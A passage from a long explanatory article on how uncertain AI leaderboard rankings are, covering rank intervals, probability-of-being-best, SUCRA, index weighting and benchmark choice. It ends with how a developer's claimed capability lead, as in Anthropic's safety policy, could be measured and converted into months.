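| King's College Hospital | 1,453 | 5th from the bottom | In the bottom quarter |
| Bourne Hall | 1,315 | 25th from the bottom | 15th to 36th from the bottom |
| Southmead General | 82 | 6th from the top | Possibly not even in the top half |

Bourne Hall had almost as many patients as King's College Hospital, but its rank interval covers 22 places. Many clinics in the middle of the table had similar success rates, so a small error in one rate could move a clinic past a lot of others.

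Ranks also exaggerated changes over time. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places in a year, although the fall in its success rate was not statistically significant. With two exceptions, no move of up to 23 places reflected a significant change. The two years' rankings had a correlation of 0.65, so the order was partly stable. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* found similar instability in the rankings of nine hospital units over six years.

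Marshall and Spiegelhalter calculated their intervals by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a plausible true success rate for each of the 52 clinics from a bell curve centred on the clinic's measured rate, then ranked the clinics by these draws. The middle 95% of a clinic's simulated ranks formed its interval.

### From gaps between scores to a range of ranks

This kind of simulation can give intervals that are too narrow when several entries are nearly equal. The measured scores already contain random error, and the simulation adds more to them. If the best of many nearly equal models scored low by chance, the simulation will rarely rank it first, and its interval may leave out first place.

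*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that resampling can give very unreliable intervals for ranks. If tied entries share the best place, the chance that the interval contains the true rank falls towards zero as the number of ties grows. The OECD has used a resampling method of this kind to report a "range of ranks" for countries in PISA, its test of school pupils.

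Mogstad and colleagues start from the gaps between scores instead, because a model's rank depends only on which rivals are ahead of it. They calculate an interval for the gap between the model and each rival, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together 95% of the time. A rival is clearly better or clearly worse if its interval lies entirely on one side of zero. With N models on the board,

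```
best possible rank  = 1 + number of models clearly better
worst possible rank = N − number of models clearly worse
```

Whenever all the gap intervals are correct, the rank interval must contain the true rank, however close the models are.

The four invented models from the comparison with the best, A to D, score 62, 59, 57 and 53, and every difference has a standard error of 2 points. The possible ranks of any one model depend on its gaps to the other three. The multiplier for three gaps is about 2.35, so a gap has to exceed 4.7 points to be clear. Model C is 5 points behind A, so A is clearly better. C's gaps to B (2 points) and D (4 points) are below the threshold, so C could be anywhere from second to fourth.

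An interval for the whole order has to allow for all six gaps at once. The multiplier rises to about 2.57 and the required gap to 5.1 points, so A's lead over C is no longer clear:

| Model | Score | Interval for this model alone | Interval as part of the whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 59 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 57 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 53 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

Each interval in the third column has a 95% chance of containing that model's true rank. The intervals in the last column are wider, so that all four are correct together 95% of the time. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) recommends the first kind for questions about one model, such as whether it is in the top five, and the second kind for decisions that depend on how several models compare. The wider intervals are also needed when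 someone searches the board for a model with an impressive interval.

Mogstad and colleagues also propose a refinement, similar to Holm's method, that can narrow the intervals. *csranks* (2024) presents software for the statistical language R that calculates such intervals.

Their results on real rankings were mixed. In PISA, the countries at the top and bottom had fairly narrow intervals. In a ranking of American areas by how well children from poor families do as adults, they could rarely tell whether a given area was relatively good or bad.

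An experiment in and around Seattle used that second ranking to help low-income families move to neighbourhoods whose estimated mobility was in the top third for the county. Mogstad and colleagues find that mobility in these neighbourhoods was not statistically significantly higher than in the others, so the families may not have moved to better places.

Rank intervals can also account for mistakes by AI judges. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) combines many AI verdicts with a small set of comparisons that both people and the AI judged. The method uses the small set to estimate how far the AI's verdicts differ from people's, then subtracts that difference from its estimates. With enough data, the intervals cover the whole ranking people would give, with whatever probability the user chooses, even if the AI is a poor judge.

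### Arena's rank spread

Arena calculates its rank spread from the confidence intervals of the separate scores. For a model M,

```
best rank  = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end
```

M gets its best rank if its true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom of its own. It gets its worst rank in the opposite case.

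This rule is too strict for comparing two models, as is any test that requires their separate intervals not to overlap. If the four invented models' errors are independent, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval of ±2.8. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than 5.5 points, whereas an ordinary test of one pair needs a difference of 3.9. Arena's rule would give A to D the same ranges as the last column of the table above.

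The rule is too lenient for long lists of close models because it requires the same gap on a board of 400 as on a board of four. With 95% intervals and independent, equally precise scores, the required gap is large enough to cover the whole order for up to five models, and one model's rank for up to about a dozen.

If M had a hundred equally good rivals, the rule would wrongly exclude M from first place about 10% of the time. Few leaderboards have that many equals at the top, so the error rate depends mainly on how many models have nearly the same score as M.

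Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can be wrong. Under its rule, model A's spread is 1–3 and model D's is 3–4. Both include third place, so A and D would count as tied, although A is 9 points ahead and its confidence interval lies entirely above D's. Overlapping confidence intervals would be a better definition of a tie, though still a generous one.

### How often each entry comes first when the tasks change

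Xu and colleagues estimate ranks by counting how often each entry lands in each position across the same resamples they use to correct the top scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the two entries tied for first place came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry came first in 26.4%.

Each resample has only one first place, which tied entries split, so the entries' shares of first places can be added. The two leading entries, both built on Anthropic's Claude, together came first in 59.5% of the resamples. Adding a developer's shares gives a rough measure of its position, but it favors developers with more entries.

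These shares estimate how often an entry would come first on another test of the same kind, not the probability that it is truly the best. If one model's true score were 80.0% and another's 79.9%, the first would certainly be better, but it would win only slightly more than half of 500-task tests. *What Comes Next?*, in which the leading system came first in 88% of resamples, also warns against reading such shares as the probability of being best.

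Xu and colleagues turn the counts into 80% rank intervals by leaving out at most 10% of the resamples at each end. The two leaders each have an interval of 1–6, and the third entry has 1–7. The fourth has 2–13, so it came first in fewer than 10% of the resamples.

They also group the entries into tiers. Starting from the top, each entry joins the current tier if its interval shares at least one position with the intervals of all the entries already there. Otherwise it starts a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier has 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place.

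The tier grows with the level chosen for the intervals, from 15 entries at 90% to 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%.

A tier can include two models even when the data show that one is better. In the example with four models, the intervals for A, B and C are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. All three include second place, so the rule would put them in one tier, even though A is clearly better than C. The 13 entries in the leading tier are also not equally likely to be best, since three entries took first place in about 86% of the resamples and the other 170 shared the rest.

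The leading tier had more than one member on 12 of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues analysed:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Entries in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 19 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 9 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 2 |
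| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 1 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 1 |

AlpacaEval 2 has the most entries but a small leading tier, while the airline test can't separate five of its seven entries. WildBench's top score needed almost no correction, but its leader still shares the leading tier with another model.

Several boards from late 2026 show a similar pattern. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026) tests how well AI agents build 3D games. Its leader came first in only 32% of 100,000 resamples, but one of the top three came first in 80%. These figures account for uncertainty from the choice of the 77 tasks, but not for variation between runs.

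*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks 39 models by how well they play games. One of its resampling methods separates 695 of the 741 pairs of models, or 94%, but only 11 of the 38 pairs with adjacent ranks. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the cause of faults in data, separates its best models from its worst but not adjacent models in the middle of the ranking.

### A benchmark with a clear leader

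Some leaders do hold first place in almost every resample. For *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 107 small benchmarks from records of AI agents at work. Each item stops just before an agent did something undesirable, such as retrying a failed job without reading the error log. The model under test writes the next step, and three AI judges grade it.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate of the nine models, 33.5%, and ranked first in 99.9% of 5,000 resamples. It was also one of the three judges, but it stayed first when the researchers removed its grades.

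The models' 95% intervals overlap heavily, so Arena's rule would miss this lead:

| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval | Rank interval from resamples | Rank spread by Arena's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 28.7–38.2 | 1 | 1–5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 24.8–34.0 | 2–4 | 1–9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.2% | 23.4–31.1 | 2–5 | 1–9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 23.5% | 19.5–27.7 | 6–9 | 2–9 |
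| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% | 19.1–26.9 | 6–9 | 2–9 |

The difference arises because all nine models took the same benchmarks, so much of the chance variation in their scores was shared, and separate intervals don't account for this. Separate intervals would be less of a problem for Arena, since its models don't all answer the same questions.

In a direct comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is 4.2 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 6.6. The lead is about 3.4 standard errors, so it remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs.

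Min and colleagues also report a break between fifth and sixth place, where GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it would not be statistically significant after the same correction.

### The probability of being best

Medical researchers often need to compare many treatments when each trial has tested only two or three. A network meta-analysis combines the trials into one set of estimates, much as the Bradley–Terry model combines votes between pairs of AI models. Researchers often report each treatment's probability of being best, the estimated chance that it has the highest true effect.

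The simulation that gives rank intervals also gives this probability. Marshall and Spiegelhalter illustrate it with three imaginary clinics:

| Clinic | Success rate | 95% interval | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3–5% | 9% |
| B | 5% | 3–7% | 21% |
| C | 6% | 3–10% | 70% |

In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a plausible true rate for every clinic. A clinic's probability of being best is the share of rounds in which its draw is the highest.

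A model with a lower score can have a higher probability of being best than any model above it, because its score is more uncertain. Suppose three established models on Arena each have a score of 1,506 ± 5, and a new model has 1,498 ± 40, where ± 40 is about the margin a couple of hundred votes would give. If the margins are 95% intervals, the new model has a 31% chance of being the best of the four, and each established model has a 23% chance.

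The new model has the lowest score but the highest probability of being best. Its true score could be far above or far below 1,506, and when it is below, the chance of being best is split among the other three models. The new model also has a 61% chance of being the worst of the four, which a list of the probabilities of being best would not show.

When an entry is ahead, more uncertainty instead lowers its chance of being best. If the new model had scored 1,506 ± 10 and its only rival 1,498 ± 5, the new model would have a 92% chance of being better. If its interval were ±5, the chance would be 99%.

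### Counting every rank

In 2011, Georgia Salanti, A. E. Ades and John Ioannidis proposed an alternative that uses all the rank probabilities. They called it the surface under the cumulative ranking curve, or SUCRA:

```
SUCRA = (P(rank 1) + P(rank 2 or better) + ... + P(rank N−1 or better)) / (N − 1)
```

A treatment that is certain to be best scores 100%, and one that is certain to be worst scores 0%. The result is the same as the average chance of beating each of the other treatments, so an entry gets no special credit for a small chance of being far ahead. For the four Arena models, SUCRA reverses the order:

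| Model | Score | Probability of being best | Probability of being worst | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each established model | 1,506 ± 5 | 23% | 13% | 55% |
| New model | 1,498 ± 40 | 31% | 61% | 35% |

Gerta Rücker and Guido Schwarzer showed in 2015 that a simple average of one-sided p-values gives nearly the same numbers as SUCRA without simulation. They argued that neither measure has a major advantage over looking at the intervals.

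SUCRA also does not show the size of a lead. If two models score 1,501 ± 0.5 and 1,500 ± 0.5, the first has a SUCRA of 99.7%, though it would win only 50.1% of votes against the second. If they score 1,520 ± 20 and 1,500 ± 20, the first has a SUCRA of only 92%, though its estimated lead is 20 times as large.

SUCRA also depends on which other entries are in the comparison. If ten models with scores near 1,300 joined the four above, SUCRA would rise from 55% to 90% for the established models and from 35% to 85% for the new one. On a board with hundreds of old models, nearly every recent one would have a SUCRA close to 100%.

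### New models with few votes

A more typical case on Arena is a leader with 1,506 ± 5 and a newcomer with 1,498 ± 10. The intervals overlap, so Arena's rule would let the newcomer's rank spread include first place. Its chance of being better than the leader is much smaller than that might suggest:

```
standard errors:         5 / 1.96 = 2.6        10 / 1.96 = 5.1

SE of the difference:    √(2.6² + 5.1²) = 5.7

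P(newcomer is better) = Φ( (1498 − 1506) / 5.7 ) = Φ(−1.40) = 8%
```

Here Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, and the calculation assumes that the two errors are unrelated. The same 8-point gap gives very different probabilities depending on how precisely Arena has measured the newcomer:

| Newcomer's score | Chance that it is better than the leader |
|---|---|
| 1,498 ± 5 | 1% |
| 1,498 ± 10 | 8% |
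| 1,498 ± 20 | 22% |
| 1,498 ± 40 | 35% |

With four times as many votes, the newcomer's interval would shrink from ±10 to ±5. If its score stayed at 1,498, its chance of being best would fall to about 1%. But the new votes could also raise its score enough to increase that chance.

The 8% is based only on the two models' votes. Suppose the true scores of the developer's recent models averaged 1,480, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Combining that record with the votes lowers the newcomer's estimate to 1,494 and its chance of being better to about 1%. But a leader's score is usually a little too high, and allowing for that would raise the newcomer's chance.

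## Why different leaderboards name different leaders

Rank intervals account for the error in one board's scores, but another board can have a different leader. On 18 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third on the company's Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Four days later, Neon was also third on Arena's text board, but behind two other Google models, and OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen. On the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied.

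The leaderboards test different things, and sampling error can't explain differences this large between them. The error bar on one leaderboard's scores doesn't account for the choice of test.

### The average and the next test

A model's average over many tests can be very precise and still be a poor guide to the next test. Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points on average over 36 tests, and the lead varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 6 points. With s for that standard deviation and N for the number of tests,

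```
standard error of the average lead     = s / √N           = 1.0 point

standard deviation of the lead on
a new test of the same kind            = √(s² + s²/N)     = 6.1 points
```

The 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from about 1 to 5 points, so A is clearly better on average. But if the leads follow a bell curve, B has a 31% chance of beating A on the next test. With 144 tests, the confidence interval would be half as wide, but B's chance of winning a new test would be the same.

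Statisticians call the range for a new result a prediction interval. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate one for ranks in two stages. They start with an ordinary rank interval for each model on each test, then combine a model's N intervals by cutting off the extremes:

```
k = (N + 1) × α / 2, rounded down

predicted best rank  = k-th smallest of the N best possible ranks
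predicted worst rank = k-th largest of the N worst possible ranks
```

Here α is the share of new tests on which the combined interval may miss. With 47 tests and α at 50%, k is 12, so the interval leaves out the 11 most extreme values at each end. If each test's own intervals have a 5% error rate, the method guarantees that the combined interval contains the true rank on a new test at least 45% of the time. In the simulations with unrelated models and no ties, the interval contained it 73–99% of the time.

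A stronger guarantee needs many tests, because α can't be smaller than 2/(N + 1), where N is the number of tests. The Artificial Analysis index has nine, so α would be at least 20% and the guarantee at most 75%. The interval would then run from the model's best possible rank on any of the nine tests to its worst. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the tests that matter, and nobody chooses benchmarks that way.

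Adding tests doesn't narrow a prediction interval much. In one simulation with 30 models, increasing the number of tests from 20 to 60 reduced the average width only from 30% to 29% of the table.

A model's prediction interval can be wide because its rank on each dataset is uncertain or because its rank varies across datasets. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets for programs that make predictions from tables of data, two of the top models, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical prediction intervals. CatBoost had wide rank intervals on most datasets, so its rank was rarely known precisely. RealMLP had narrow intervals on some datasets and wide ones on others, and its rank varied a lot. More data would help to estimate CatBoost's rank, but it wouldn't make RealMLP's results more consistent across datasets.

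### Subjects, wording and topics

In a second paper, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how much of the variation on MMLU comes from its subjects. They used results for 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. The models' average scores were the same in every analysis, and only the unit of comparison changed:

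| One observation is | Observations per model | Resulting rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One question with one wording | 570,000 | Every model has a single rank |
| One wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Almost the same |
| One subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | Some overlap, and three models could be fourth |

The precise ranks in the top row apply only to these exact questions and wordings. Someone who wants to know how the models would rank on other subjects needs the bottom row. The smaller number of observations doesn't explain the wider intervals there, because a random 57 of the 100 wordings still gave consistent, precise ranks.

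MMLU's subjects also differed in how well they separated the models. On clinical knowledge the models fell into distinct groups, but on virology nearly all of them were indistinguishable. These subjects are all multiple-choice exams, so a coding test and a vote between two chat answers probably differ much more than the subjects do.

The wording of the instructions hardly mattered on MMLU, but on Arena the topic of the user's question matters a lot. Avelar Menendez and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to about 140,000 Arena votes in which each model's strength depends on the question:

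```
strength on a question = basic strength + adjustment for each tag on the question
```

The ten tags include code, maths and creative writing. Among ten widely used models, two nearly swapped places between a mixture of tags for complex coding and one for creative work:

| Model | Rank on complex coding | Rank on creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 10 (interval 10) | 1 (interval 1) |
| Qwen-Max | 2 (interval 1–3) | 9 (interval 4–10) |

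Four different models ranked first on at least one of the ten individual tags, but on nine of the tags the top model's interval also included lower ranks. The exception was Grok-4 on questions that ask for something specific. Each of the 100 intervals has a 5% error rate, so a reader who scans them all for striking results should expect a few to be wrong.

Arena's overall score averages over whatever its visitors happen to ask. If they started asking more coding questions, the leader could change even if every model stayed the same.

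### How weights choose the winner

An index that averages several tests has to give each one a weight. Suppose A is better at coding and B is better at science:

| Model | Coding | Science | Average, equal weights | Average, 40% coding and 60% science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 69.0 | 68.8 |

If A leads B by 10 points on coding and B leads A by 8 on science, A has the higher average only when coding's weight is above 8/(10 + 8), or 44%. Two leaderboards that weight the tests differently can therefore rank different developers first, even if neither test has any error.

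Something similar probably decided first place in October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported on 28 October that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index with 59 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had led with 58 the day before. Carbon scored highest on four of the nine tests, but not on coding or office work.

One component, with a weight of 5%, rewards models for not making up answers to factual questions. Carbon's hallucination rate, or how often it makes up answers, was 11%, and Opus 5.5's was 50%. This difference gave Carbon an advantage of 0.05 × (89 − 50), or about 2 points, which is twice its lead. If Artificial Analysis had dropped the component and scaled up the other weights, Opus 5.5 would almost certainly have stayed first. But a reader who worries about invented answers might reasonably give the component more than 5%.

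Converting scores to a common scale also affects how much each test counts. Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, with Elo ratings. It subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%, so a 100-point Elo lead adds 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that, as would doubling the weight.

Changing the tests in an index can reorder models that haven't changed. When Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced Google's new model on 30 September, Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index, with two new tests, upgrades to three others and new weights:

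| Model | Score on 30 September | Score on version 5, 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 |

The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model also grew from 3 points to 12. The top open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so someone using this index to compare countries could have reached quite different conclusions before and after the change.

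Testers sometimes change an index when they already know how the leading models score. On 4 September, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.2 of its index, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Within days, it replaced two more tests, and the two models tied at 53. Astra scored highest on both new tests.

A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site, wrote that the older index had put Astra level with its predecessor, and that Artificial Analysis rushed the update because this looked wrong. Artificial Analysis says that it had been planning changes for months, that the test it removed was saturated, and that private tests make the index harder to game. These are good reasons to change an index, but they don't make the new ranking independent of the earlier results.

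### One test, several setups

Two scores on the same test may not be comparable either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles from the organisation ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. A rival that scored 80% with the standard setup would be ahead of Astra or behind it, depending on which of Astra's scores is used.

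A model's settings can also change its rank. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" setting and 28.0% at "xhigh", which should make it think harder. The first score is level with the highest that Artificial Analysis has measured, and the second is slightly below Carbon's 28.4%. The test has only 100 tasks, so chance may account for part of the difference.

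Measures with the same name can be almost unrelated. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI revised the figure to 2% within hours, and revised the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. On the test that Artificial Analysis uses, Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. On both measures, Astra improved a lot on Sol, but comparing OpenAI's 2% for Astra with the other test's 11% for Carbon would be meaningless.

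### Choosing the board after seeing the results

A developer that looks at all the results first can nearly always find one it leads, because there are so many tests, settings and weights to choose from. Like repeated looks at one leaderboard, this gives even a weak developer many chances to come first. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs 14 evaluations besides the nine in its index. If the 23 results were independent, a developer with a 5% chance of leading each one would have a 69% chance of leading at least one. First place on a test named in advance is therefore much stronger evidence than first place on a test chosen after seeing the results.

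Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which lowers the 69% figure. But developers can also choose among subscores, settings, price brackets and categories such as open-weight models, which raises it.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how the choice of tests can change which model leads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it the most intelligent model in the world and cites scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a tie on both of its main indices. Astra led on three of the tests in the Intelligence Index, and Fable 5.1 beat it on others, including AA-Briefcase. On GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from a set of work tasks by OpenAI, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also still led every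 other model on one subscore, the presentation quality of its office work.

Google and Anthropic had the same kind of choice in the autumn, and each could truthfully claim to lead. Google could cite Carbon's first place on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic could cite Opus 5.5's first place on the Coding Agent Index, published by the same company as the Intelligence Index, where it led Carbon by 62 to 59. Anthropic could also cite GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強* reports that Carbon was a close second to Opus 5.5 on that benchmark.

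### Models that are missing from the boards

Leaderboards can rank only the models that developers let them test. On 3 September, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best entry on the Intelligence Index, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth. Google's chief executive had said a much larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June, but it had not appeared. Meta's chief AI officer responded to Google's position with "gemini who?" Four weeks later Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra, and by the end of October Carbon was first.

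Large models take months to develop, so Google was probably much closer to the lead in early September than its tenth-place ranking suggested. Anyone comparing the laboratories' capabilities then would have needed to know about models that no leaderboard listed.

Differences in release policy can therefore look like differences in ability. At the Epoch index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a developer that tests its models for three months longer than its rivals before releasing them will appear about 3.5 points behind, even if its research is equally advanced. That gap is larger than the 2.2 points by which new leaders on the index have beaten the old ones on average.

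Leaderboards can also include models that most people can't use. Argon and Carbon were available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published their scores. Carbon's first place was good evidence of what Google had built, but most buyers that day had to choose among other models.

### The case for one index, and the case against

Artificial Analysis accepts that its index has limits and may not suit every use, but argues that it is a more useful summary than any other single measure. The strongest statistical argument for an index is that its tests and weights are fixed before most new models arrive, so a developer can't pick whichever of the nine tests favors it. Readers also have only one result to look up.

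Averaging also reduces noise. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone can give its scores a standard error of up to 6 points. The index's eight tests other than AA-Briefcase, whose Elo scores need a separate calculation, together contribute a standard error of at most about 1.5 points if they are independent. That limit is much lower than for any small test, but still above the one-point gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5.

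The main argument against an index is that its weights reflect somebody's priorities, which few readers will share. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, although Astra led on work in a computer terminal, 59% to 52%, and Fable led on long office projects. The score also left out price, which was $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable. The index mainly covers English text, and Artificial Analysis reports results for speech and other languages separately.

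Machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses the index as a broad check on new models. He records the date and version with each score because a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

Publishing the component scores keeps most of the benefits of an index and lets readers apply their own weights. If one model leads on every component, it leads under any weights. Otherwise, readers can calculate how much the weights would have to change for another model to come first. In the example with coding and science, moving 6 percentage points of weight from coding to science is enough.

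## Stating a lead so that a decision can rest on it

Anthropic has promised to delay its own work in certain circumstances, including when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, applies this promise when Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a "significant lead".

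This wording is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current.

Anthropic's earlier promises depended less openly on its rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, though an escape clause let it lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, arguing that a developer that pauses alone falls behind less careful ones.

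A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic didn't name the future models or give dates, so outsiders can't tell whether such a model is imminent. If one is, the promise to delay depends on the evidence about competitors.

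Anthropic does not define "clear" or "significant" numerically, and it accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds. It also says it might pause in other circumstances.

### Two ways to be wrong

If Anthropic wrongly concludes that it leads, it will delay while an equally strong competitor carries on. Anthropic would lose revenue and influence. If its own argument is right, the public would also be worse off, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

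If Anthropic misses a lead it has, it will carry on when it could have waited, and most of the extra risk will fall on people outside the company. If it wrongly concludes that it leads, the mistake is also easier to correct, since the obligation lapses once a rival produces an equally good model, whereas Anthropic can't recover time it didn't spend on safety.

Suppose that Anthropic judged its lead by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the difference between its best model and the best rival had a standard error of 2 points. That is about right if each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A stricter rule for declaring a lead makes one error rarer and the other more common:

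| Measured lead needed to declare a lead | Declares a lead when there is none | Misses a true lead of 3 points | Misses a true lead of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50% | 7% | 0.1% |
| More than 2.0 points | 16% | 31% | 2% |
| More than 3.3 points | 5% | 56% | 9% |
| More than 4.7 points | 1% | 80% | 25% |

The usual 5% standard would miss a true 3-point lead more than half the time. Which row is best depends on what each error costs:

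```
delay if P(lead) > cost of a false lead / (cost of a false lead + cost of a missed lead)
```

If acting on a false lead and missing a real one are equally harmful, Anthropic should delay whenever a lead is more likely than not. If missing a real lead is four times as harmful, it should delay whenever the probability of a lead exceeds 20%. Requiring a 95% probability makes sense only if acting on a false lead is 19 times as harmful as missing a real one.

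The company that judges the evidence of its own lead would also lose money from a delay, so it has a reason to require strong evidence. Williams and Freund describe a similar incentive under the old policy, when declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards. Advertising creates the opposite incentive, so a developer could claim to lead in a launch post and still find no clear evidence of a lead when applying its safety policy.

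Leaderboards are a weak basis for either judgement, because the promise concerns what competitors will soon develop. Google rose from tenth to first on the Artificial Analysis index in less than two months.

Developers also withhold the evidence that would help most. The evaluation group METR had access to internal data when it studied how fast Anthropic is progressing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. If every laboratory does this, none can be sure how far ahead it is.

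One partial remedy is to let outsiders see unreleased work. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies host embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies, they could perhaps confirm a lead without publishing the evidence.

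### A lead in months

Someone deciding how long to wait needs to know how much time a lead is worth. The usual conversion is

```
lead in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year
```

Epoch AI finds that its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 3-point gap equals about 2.6 months. If the gap has a standard error of 2 points, its 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points. In months, that is −0.8 to 5.9, so the lead could be nothing or almost half a year.

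The slope has an error too. The scatter of the 13 leading models around Epoch AI's line implies a standard error of about 0.6 points a year. Combining the two relative errors gives

```
relative error in months = √( (2/3)² + (0.6/14)² ) = 0.67
```

which is almost the same as the relative error of the gap alone.

The choice of trend matters much more. Epoch AI fits a separate line to models without reasoning training, which improved by only 6 points a year. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the start of the 14-point trend. Even within that trend, the pace depends on which leading models begin and end the period:

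| Pace used for the conversion | Points a year | A 3-point lead, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 6.0 |
| From o1 to GPT-5 Pro (December 2024 to October 2025) | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Trend since September 2024 | 14 | 2.6 |
| From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro (October 2025 to April 2026) | 21 | 1.7 |
| Twice the trend | 28 | 1.3 |

The last row is a real possibility. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. If the whole index sped up by the same amount, a 3-point lead would shrink to 2.0 months at 1.3 times the speed and 0.9 months at 3 times.

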